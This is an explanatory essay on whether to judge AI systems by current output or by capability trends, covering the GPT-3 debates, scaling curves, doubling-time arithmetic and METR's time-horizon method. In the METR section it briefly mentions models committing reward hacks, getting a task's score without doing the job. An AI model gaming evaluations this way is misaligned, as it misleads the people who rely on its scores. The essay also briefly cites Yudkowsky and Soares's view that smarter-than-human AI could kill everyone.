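# Judging an AI System by Its Capability Trend Rather Than Its Current Output

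## Two ways to judge the same AI system

People judge an AI system either by what it does today or by the trend of improvement it belongs to. They often reach different conclusions depending on which they use, and the conclusions differed sharply for GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and it can write a continuation when given an opening. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2 a year earlier.

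In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis (2020) judged GPT-3 by its errors. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours some cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with, "You are now dead." Its solution for getting a wide table through a doorway was to cut the door in half with a table saw. When asked where the clothes left at the dry cleaner's were, it generated, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis concluded that the model learns correlations between words and nothing about the world. They doubted that it was an important step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that reasons about as broadly as a person does.

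In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) called GPT-3 "scary", largely because of a set of graphs. Earlier that year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had plotted the prediction error of language models against the computing power used to train them, and the points fell on a smooth curve. GPT-3, 117 times larger than GPT-2, fell on it too. Branwen had expected the returns to fade by about 100 billion parameters. When they did not, he took more seriously the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence comes from simple networks trained at a large enough scale. He thought GPT-3's design was "magnificently obsolete" and its training data poor, but he saw these faults as reasons to expect more from its successors, because somebody could fix them. He also admitted that he had no idea which abilities a further fall in error would bring.

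*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on 15 prompts that GPT-2 or GPT-3 had failed. GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly. Gary Marcus still held in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI.

It would be too neat to file Marcus and Davis under "output" and Branwen under "trend". Marcus and Davis made a claim about the trend as well: GPT-2 had the same weaknesses, and a hundredfold increase in data had helped "only a bit". Branwen's own formula comes surprisingly close to agreeing with them. It reads

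loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text (lower is better) and C is the computing power spent on training. Multiply C by 100 and the loss shrinks by a factor of 100^(−0.048), or about 0.80. A hundred times the computing power takes a fifth off the error. That is only a bit, and it is also exactly on schedule. What divided the two sides was whether small, regular falls in prediction error add up to anything that matters.

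(Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss. That looks generous. He worked out GPT-2's figure with base-2 logarithms, while losses on this kind of curve are normally in natural logarithms. In common units the fall is nearer a quarter.)

### Output, capability, trend, significance

*Current output* is what a user or buyer sees a system produce today, including errors like the one in the fatal grape juice example.

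*Capability* is what a system can do at a stated rate of success when it is well prompted and equipped. The juice story shows how far this can differ from a single output. When Marcus and Davis recast the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe. They were unimpressed because a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. This is true, and it is why the definition includes a rate of success. One correct answer found by rewording the question proves little unless we also know how often the system fails.

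A *capability trend* is the measured change in capability across successive systems, plotted against release date or the resources used. This change is hard to measure, as the first attempts to retest GPT-3 showed. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried six of the published failures on a newer version of the model, and in *My Bet* he scored it at 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran their whole collection, including the old successes, and found a much smaller improvement, from 45% success in 2020 to 50% in 2022. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Their own retest found some decline, such as the newer model failing to add up the frogs on a log (six, less two, plus three), which the older model had done correctly.

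This is a serious objection. A system that gets every question right half the time, at random, would on average get three of six earlier failures right on a retest, even if nobody had changed it. Much of Alexander's 4.5 could be luck of this kind.

But the full rerun used eighty prompts, too few to tell 45% from 50%, because chance alone moves the gap between two such scores by around seven points. Neither figure was a general success rate, since Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard and had thrown out those that a game running on GPT-3 handled sensibly.

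GPT-4's perfect score is harder to attribute to luck, since a system guessing by coin flip would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 tries. The remaining concern is that the prompts had been on the web for years and could have been in the training data. Commenters on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* raised this concern, and one of them reworded a couple of the prompts and saw no drop in performance. That offers some reassurance, but it is weak evidence.

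*Significance* is how much a system matters to a stated decision, through its own effects or as evidence about its successors. The question "is this system important?" can't be answered until someone names the decision and a date. In August 2020, a clinic deciding whether to let GPT-3 answer patients' questions that autumn should have cared about the grape juice error and hardly at all about Branwen's curve. For a university deciding which kinds of language research to fund until 2025, the curve mattered a great deal and the error was of little use. A publisher about to sign a three-year contract with a translation agency needed both kinds of evidence, and also needed to know how soon it could get out of the contract. The clinic could reject GPT-3 and the university could rebuild its programme around models like it without either making a mistake.

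Much of the later argument between the two camps is about how much the improvement matters. In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), his reply to Alexander, Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change." He denied that the trend mattered for the question he cared about, which was whether such models understand the world.

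Branwen had the opposite problem: he was about right on capability but misjudged what people would do with it. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), he expected models to keep improving, and they did. He also expected the technology giants to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, the giants rushed to follow, and Branwen later marked this as his most important wrong prediction.

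### What makes the models better

People can't plot a trend from anecdotes, so they compare models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a typical example.

Benchmark scores rise because developers train models with more computing power ("compute"), more or better data, and better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute. Training starts with a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The network predicts a piece of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has recently grown about 5-fold a year, and the size of training datasets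 about 2.5-fold. It also cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year.

*Reinforcement learning* comes after this first stage. Developers give the model tasks, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs. A computer can quickly check the result of a *verifiable task*, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a test, so no person needs to judge it. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by taking an existing model, giving it many hard problems, and training it to do more of whatever it did when it got them right. By the end of 2025, all the major general-purpose models went through this kind of training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can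 track*.

The main product of that training is the *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified the answer line by line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, then answered "coffee bean".

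Generating this extra text takes compute every time someone asks a question, but working through more steps often produces a better answer. Developers can therefore raise capability after training by letting the model work for longer. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

This makes it important to record which model was tested and how long it was given to reason. In February 2025 Gary Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and income, and the table left out some states. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, put the same request to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI was selling for $20 a month, and got all 50. Marcus had fairly described what a non-paying user would see,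 but his test was already out of date as evidence about the *frontier model*, a model at or near the highest capability available when it is released.

### Doubling

Quantities such as training compute have grown *exponentially*, which means that they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The handiest description of such growth is its *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double. From that, one formula gives the growth over any period:

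multiple = 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the length of software task AI agents can complete, a measure called the time horizon, doubles roughly every seven months. A quantity growing at that rate doubles about 24 / 7 = 3.43 times in two years, which multiplies it by 2^3.43, or about 10.8. If it were 10 today, it would be about 108 in two years.

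| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8× | 64× | 512× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 10.8× | 35× |
| 12 months | 2× | 4× | 8× |

Three months' difference in the doubling time hardly matters at first. After three years it separates 35 from 512.

The same formula also gives the doubling time, which is the elapsed time divided by the base-2 logarithm of the multiple. Growth of 5 times a year is 2.32 doublings in 12 months, or one every 5.2 months.

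A projection needs to state the elapsed time as carefully as the doubling time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030 in one place and roughly 3,000-fold growth in another. Both figures fit a growth rate of 5 times a year, the first over three years (5^3 = 125) and the second over five (5^5 = 3,125). The two extra years change the result by a factor of 25, so a projection without a start date is close to useless.

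On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks flat for years and then rises sharply, no matter when the graph ends. A *logarithmic axis* gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend shows a slowdown. The scale of both axes matters, however. Branwen's curve is straight only when error and compute are both on logarithmic axes, and the straight line there shows diminishing returns, since each further reduction of the error by a fifth requires 100 times as much compute.

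Branwen asked whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity." A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its early part looks so much like an exponential that a straight line on a logarithmic axis cannot, without further tests, rule out a bend just past the last data point.

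## Decide whether the trend is the right evidence

The argument for judging an AI system by its trend has four premises, but most people who make it state only the first.

1. The system belongs to a series that has improved regularly.
2. The improvement will last through the period the decision covers.
3. The measured quantity tracks abilities that matter to the decision.
4. Those abilities will have the expected effects.

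A software company might decide not to hire ten junior programmers because it expects AI models to do their work within two years. It may be right that models have completed longer and longer programming tasks and that this will continue for two more years. The plan still fails if the test tasks are nothing like work on the company's own tangled code, which would make the third premise false. It also fails if the models do the work but the company needs the junior programmers to check it, which would make the fourth premise false.

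Each premise needs a different test. Testing the first means choosing a quantity and fitting a curve to it. Testing the second means checking whether the curve is already bending and whether the money, chips and data behind it can keep growing. The third requires comparing test scores with real work, and the fourth requires working out what people and firms would do with the new capability, and how fast.

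The probabilities of the premises multiply. Someone who gives the first of four premises an 80% chance, and each later one 80% if those before it hold, should give the conclusion 0.8^4, or about 41%. Whether that is enough depends on the decision. A company should probably start retraining its staff at those odds if it can do so cheaply, but it should want better odds before closing its only training programme.

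Anyone who judges by current output also assumes that the systems on sale while the decision is in force will be much like the one tested. The clinic in the last section could rely on that, but the university could not.

### The first step fallacy

An early objection to trend-based judgement comes from machine translation. In the 1950s researchers quickly got computers to replace words one by one using a stored dictionary, and many thought that a working translation system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were only the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quoted him and added that five American government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years, and that the main result was learning how complicated language is.

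Bar-Hillel later made the point more generally in a talk that Dreyfus quoted in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to believe that only technical work remains. But the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little, he said, is "very much smaller than the next step", which is doing it well.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, thought Bar-Hillel was too generous in objecting only that the goal was further off than it looked. Dreyfus argued that nobody can claim even an easy first step without some reason to think that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal, and he suspected that some celebrated programs were "strides in the opposite direction". In 1965 he had compared such claims to those of a man who climbs a tree and reports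 tangible progress towards the moon.

By 2012 Dreyfus had defined the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has from the start been moving along "a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement would count as progress. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes this definition and applies it to newer systems, including GPT-3, which admirers had called a step toward general intelligence.

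The man climbing a tree to reach the moon is a harder case for trend-based judgement than he first appears, because he does get nearer with every branch. A graph of his height against time could rise steadily until he reaches the top of the tree.

Computers now do well at two of Dreyfus's own examples, chess and translation, but the early methods led to success only in chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, in 1997, with a much faster version of the early programs' search through possible moves. Simon's date was badly wrong but the method worked, much as Bar-Hillel would have expected. Today's good translation programs are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. They did not grow out of the dictionary programs of the 1950s, so Dreyfus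 was right about that path. His forecast that significant progress in such areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort" did worse, since ordinary digital computers now play chess and translate well.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Much of it attacks Dreyfus's competence, but Papert also asked a good question. Dreyfus had said that the field was stagnating, and Papert asked how he measured progress and how much of it would change his mind. Dreyfus treated chess as a yes-or-no matter, when some computers already played it to some degree. Papert wanted to know how much better they could get, for instance on a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Dreyfus had also written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert recounted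 that, while a later paper by Dreyfus was in press, he arranged for Dreyfus to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly.

Dreyfus's claim that AI was stagnating was itself a claim about a trend. He based it on a handful of early programs, some of them probably full of bugs, and extrapolated to a limit close by. A sceptic who expects progress to stop needs trend data as much as an optimist does.

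Papert also offered examples rather than a series, but one of them shows how a trend can mislead. A robot arm at MIT took minutes to pick up a block, which Dreyfus thought a bad sign. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program. They had cut the time tenfold while Dreyfus's paper was in press, but Papert insisted that this meant nothing either, because the time depended on the equipment they happened to use. A graph of the times would have looked impressive without measuring progress in AI.

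### When there is a measured path

A trend has to be based on several systems measured in the same way, including the ones that disappointed, rather than on one success. The scale has to rank tasks by difficulty, because a plain count of solved problems rises quickly while easy ones remain, which misled early machine translation researchers. A trend line drawn before later systems existed should roughly predict their results. The goal also has to lie somewhere on the scale.

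The man in the tree could pass all of these tests for a while, but anyone who looks up can see where the tree stops. So a regular series answers Bar-Hillel's objection fairly well but Dreyfus's only in part. Answering Dreyfus fully also requires knowing what drives the improvement.

The best-known series of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, called its 50% *time horizon*. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since GPT-2 in 2019. For models since 2023, on a newer set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days.

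*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. In every variation the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 131 days, that shift is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months. The growth rate is therefore better known than the horizons, and it matters more over a year or longer.

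One possible bias would change the trend line's slope instead of shifting the whole line. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the times recorded for those tasks are too short, and the error grows as the tasks get harder. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

Human working time also may not rank tasks by how hard they are for a machine. Another fallacy on Mitchell's list is that what is easy for people is easy for computers. People can hold a conversation or walk down a crowded pavement with little thought, but for decades machines that played good chess could do neither. A scale in human hours works best for comparing tasks of one kind, such as programming, and poorly for comparing tasks of all kinds.

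In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Samuel Hammond sides with the extrapolators against people who wait for the evidence. He accuses those who keep underestimating AI of "exponential blindness". His example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint which argued that METR's apparent exponential was really an S-curve about to level off. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and both were in line with the exponential. This is a better test than any fit to old data, since nobody had used those models to draw the line. But it covers only a short period, so it is weak evidence about 2031. Hammond's labels are a bit unfair, because a series of measurements is evidence, and someone who reads it carefully is being as empirical as someone who waits for job losses to show up in the statistics.

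Hammond compares the launch of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back before a tsunami while most people on the beach carry on as before. The comparison assumes what is in dispute, that a much larger change is coming. A retreating sea is a good warning because people have recorded many tsunamis and know what follows, but AI has no comparable earlier cases.

### Which height of the line matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone, but they don't cite the rising trend line as evidence. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. They object that the line doesn't show what an AI will be able to do at each point. For example,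 *perplexity*, another measure of prediction error, can be projected, but nobody could have said in advance which perplexity goes with which standard of chess. Likewise, nobody knows at what point on the line an AI becomes able to kill everyone.

This objection applies fully to Branwen's loss curve, as he had already admitted. It applies less to the time horizon, because a manager has some idea of what a 40-hour programming task is and what it would be worth to have it done. But that idea is limited, since succeeding half the time on a well-defined test task is much less than finishing a week of work. And no choice of units will show where the threshold that Yudkowsky and Soares care about lies.

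If we don't know what level of AI capability is dangerous, we can't know that it is far above the current level. This uncertainty therefore shouldn't reassure people who expect little from AI.

The objection provides a useful first step for ordinary decisions. Before looking at any curve, the person deciding should write down the level of capability that would change the decision. For the software company, that might be "completes a typical two-week ticket from our own backlog, four times out of five, with less than a day of checking". If nobody can write such a sentence, even a steep trend is not yet evidence about the decision.

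### Skills that are not on the line yet

A trend line can only cover tasks that models already do. The software company might accept every premise about programming and still assume that its people will keep handling customers, budgets and strategy.

Michael Dickens thinks this is a mistake. In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), on his blog Philosophical Multicore, he argues that expecting AI to improve at coding and mathematics without gaining new skills is a bold prediction that recent history contradicts. In 2021 models could not reliably do arithmetic and could write only short pieces of code. When he wrote in August 2026, AI was answering century-old mathematical conjectures every week. So when a project needs both X and Y, he is suspicious of plans to use AI for X because it is good at X today and leave Y to people. Over several years the method for X will go out of date,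 and AI may well learn Y. In 2023, for instance, some people worked hard to become "LLM whisperers", who knew how to word a request to get the best from a language model. Newer models made the skill almost worthless within a couple of years.

Dickens does not claim to know which skills will come next or in what order, which limits what a planner can do with his argument. His list also consists of skills that AI did gain, while Mitchell lists forecasts that were not met on time. A 2016 headline promised ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected more than a million within a year. Driverless taxis do now carry passengers in several American cities, but they came years late and in far smaller numbers. A plan that needs AI to have a skill by a certain date can fail even if AI does eventually learn it.

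Whether a capability trend is good evidence about judgement is still an open question. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and it includes tasks without a clear right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, so the company's trend in programming is weak evidence about strategy. But the test-design result is a single measurement, and treating it as a permanent limit would repeat Dreyfus's error with the chess programs.

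In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, says that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. Tasks it cannot do at all have no trend to extrapolate, so he would estimate their difficulty from first principles, considering how much computing power the human brain uses for the task, how much training data exists, and how easily a developer can tell success from failure.

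Several extrapolations have failed because they assumed the future would resemble the past. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne reasoned that a computer can do only what a programmer can write procedures for, an assumption that deep learning overturned. In 2016 a well-known table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation.

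Erdil mainly criticizes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation starts with the roughly 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect. Automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks firms save 30% of labour costs, and labour is half of all costs, so total costs fall by 15% and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for a technology that is "LLMs, but better". Its weakness is that the 20% and 23% figures describe what AI could do, and do affordably, at the time. If within ten years AI could do 40% of tasks and automation were cost-effective for 60% of them, the same calculation would give 4.2%, about five times as much,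 with the other assumptions unchanged.

Erdil's own estimate shows that first principles can produce a forecast, but only a rough one. He reckons that matching a brain takes 10^15 operations a second, and that training one takes 10^24 operations, since a person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30. Developers already have that much computing power, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and physical limits suggest that it used at most 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that the number of operations developers need to find one is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between what they have used so far (perhaps 10^30) and 10^45. If their total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, they cover 3 of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for doubts about the model, but then says the true figure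 should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The halving and the even spread are both guesses. With an upper limit of 10^40, the 20% becomes 30%, and with a starting point of 10^26, the low end of his range for past spending, it becomes 16%. None of these figures is reliable enough to base a budget on. The exercise is still better than extrapolating from a row of zeros, which would put any new skill decades away until the month it appears. It also gives a rough order in which skills will arrive, and that order has held up well so far. In March 2025 Erdil disputed an influential view that scientific reasoning would resist automation, arguing that evolution gave people much better algorithms for seeing and moving than for science. Seventeen months later, Dickens could write about those conjectures.

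Erdil and Dickens agree that AI will gain skills it lacks today, but they disagree about how anyone could know this. Dickens extrapolates from AI's record of gaining skills, while Erdil wants a specific reason to expect progress on each task. Erdil's approach is more useful for the software company because the company can check whether enough data exists for customer handling or budgeting and whether anyone can score the result.

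### A rule based on lead time

How much the trend matters depends on the *lead time*, the time between the latest measurement and the decision-maker's next chance to change course. The publisher in the last section, who is about to sign a three-year translation contract, has a lead time of three years if the contract is binding and three months if it has a three-month exit clause.

The table shows how much the measure grows over three lead times. The middle column uses METR's doubling time of 131 days, the slower one uses the doubling time for the whole series, and the faster one halves the 131 days. There is some reason to consider the faster pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Doubling the rate of progress may not halve the doubling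 time, but the estimate shows that a trend can speed up as well as slow down.

| Lead time | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 65.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.03× | 1.04× | 1.08× |
| 18 months | 7× | 18× | 330× |
| 5 years | 640× | 15,700× | 250 million× |

Suppose that the best model today has a time horizon of 10 hours.

The trend doesn't help with a purchase made today, because the horizon grows by only about 23 minutes in a week, far less than the error in measuring it. An office that wants a coding assistant on a monthly subscription should try the candidates on fifty of its own recent jobs, count the failures and buy the best one. It should test the same version it would pay for.

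**An 18-month rule.** A regulator drafts a rule on AI programming agents that will take effect in 18 months. The draft exempts projects that would take a person more than 40 hours, because no model can complete them. How long will that stay true? The time to reach a given level is

doubling time × log₂(level needed / level now)

Going from 10 hours to 40 takes log₂(4) = 2 doublings, which is 262 days at the recent pace and 392 days at the slower one. Both are well short of 18 months (548 days), so at either pace the exemption would be out of date before it came into force. The regulator should therefore base this decision on the trend, though the failures of today's agents still show what kinds of harm to look for. A better draft would apply the duties whenever a model reaches a measured level of capability, so that an error in the projected date would matter much less.

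The regulator does need the trend to last that long. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander proposes what he calls Lindy's Law as a default for people who do not understand what drives a trend. It gives a trend that has lasted T years even odds of lasting another T years. In the simplest version, the chance that the trend breaks within the next t years is t / (T + t). Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T seven years, and gets a 22% chance of a break within two years. The same formula gives a 9% to 13% chance of a break within the 262 to 392 days that matter to the regulator.

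Alexander says this is a rule for the ignorant, and its result depends on when the trend began. If we date the trend from 2023, when the pace increased, T is about four years and the regulator's risk is 15% to 21%, which is still low enough to act on the trend.

For a five-year plan, the same formula gives a 42% chance of a break if the clock starts in 2019 and 56% if it starts in 2023. At the slower pace, a 10-hour horizon grows to about 6,400 hours in that time, or about three years of full-time work for one person. If it doubles every 131 days, it grows to 157,000 hours, or 78 years. No employer has ever set one person a 78-year task, and no one could time it, so the number no longer describes an ability. At that distance Yudkowsky and Soares are plainly right about the height of the line, and Erdil also advises against anchoring on the current rate of change beyond a few years.

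Current output is no better a guide. A ministry that relied on it to decide how many programmers to train by 2031 would be assuming that AI stands still for five years, after a period in which METR's measure has doubled at least every seven months or so. The ministry needs the trend for the first year or two. After that, it needs Erdil's kind of reasoning about which tasks are hard, and some knowledge of whether the inputs can keep growing. It can also make some decisions later. The number of student places can change every year, so the ministry can set next year's number using next year's measurements. A new building commits it for decades, so the case for building has to hold whether AI progress plateaus or speeds up.

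## Choose a quantity that can be extrapolated

The projections in the last section used METR's time horizon rather than the benchmark percentages that companies publish when they release a model. Percentages are easier to find, but they extrapolate badly because a score can't pass 100% and doesn't approach it in a straight line.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a benchmark score follows a sigmoid as models improve. The score stays near zero while the test is too hard, rises fastest in the middle, and levels off once the test is too easy. The table applies that assumption to an invented series of models whose capability grows by the same amount every year.

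| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain in points | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

Extending the year 4 gain of 23 points predicts year 5 correctly, overshoots year 6 by eight points and gives 119% for year 7. Someone who looks only at years 5 to 7 sees the annual gain drop from 23 points to 7 and may announce a plateau, even though the models improved at the same pace throughout.

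Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), partly fixes the problem. The series becomes −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, which is a straight line. But the conversion works well only in the middle of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, going from 95 correct to 97 adds 0.53 to the log-odds, while going from 97 to 99 adds 1.12, more than a year's progress in the invented series. If two of the questions have wrong answer keys, a model that answers everything correctly will score only 98.

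A benchmark reaches *saturation* when models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate within years, and some within months. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is better than its o1, but both would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A test can also be too hard to show differences between models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

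Test makers also choose their questions with current models in mind. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the time horizon method, writes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. Scores on a new test therefore start near zero and climb quickly, almost by design. If scores on five tests each rose from 10% to 90% in two years, that would partly reflect how well the test makers guessed what would soon be possible, so the five results would be weaker evidence of fast progress than they seem.

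A measure worth extrapolating needs a ceiling that models won't reach until well after the dates that matter. It also has to cover many generations of models, which few tests do. Epoch AI's search for an acceleration in AI capabilities was limited by a shortage of benchmarks that span enough releases. The trend has to continue when the tasks change, because the test's makers will eventually have to replace them. Finally, it has to be known how the measure relates to useful work. Branwen's loss curve covers several generations and has no obvious ceiling nearby, but it has no known link to useful work.

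A trend needs steps of a known size, which a ranking doesn't provide. On METR's test-design task from the last section, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". That is progress, but nobody can say how large the step was or when to expect another like it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

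### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures models in human working time, which has no upper limit. The suite it has used since January 2026 contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks take humans from a second to more than 20 hours, and most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR first times people on its tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages would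 make the recorded times about 25% longer. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate.

METR gives each model tools and a program that manages its work, and tests this setup on a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on every task in the main suite. METR uses software and reviewers to look for *reward hacks*, attempts in which the model got the score without doing the job, and corrects those scores.

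The results are a mass of passes and fails at many different task lengths. METR fits this curve to them:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so that twenty near-copies of one task don't dominate the result.

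For any other success rate p, the length is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 40% at four-hour tasks. With only two points, we can solve for the curve by hand.

1. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 at half an hour and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 at four hours, a fall of 1.791.
2. Four hours is eight times half an hour, and ln 8 = 2.079. So β = 1.791 / 2.079 = 0.86.
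3. At half an hour, β × ln(h / 30 minutes) = 1.386. So ln(h / 30) = 1.61, and h is about 5 × 30 = 150 minutes.

The model's 50% horizon is two and a half hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. On the same curve, it has a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

That fivefold gap is typical. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons and grew along a similar trend. The software company in the last section wanted two-week tickets done four times out of five. Two weeks is 80 working hours, so the company should wait for a 50% horizon of about 400 hours rather than 80.

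A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who runs the model again after a failure will often get a second failure.

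### What the hours do not mean

A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person. People easily misread it as ten hours of running unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a task that takes a person ten minutes still counts as ten minutes if an agent spends all night on it.

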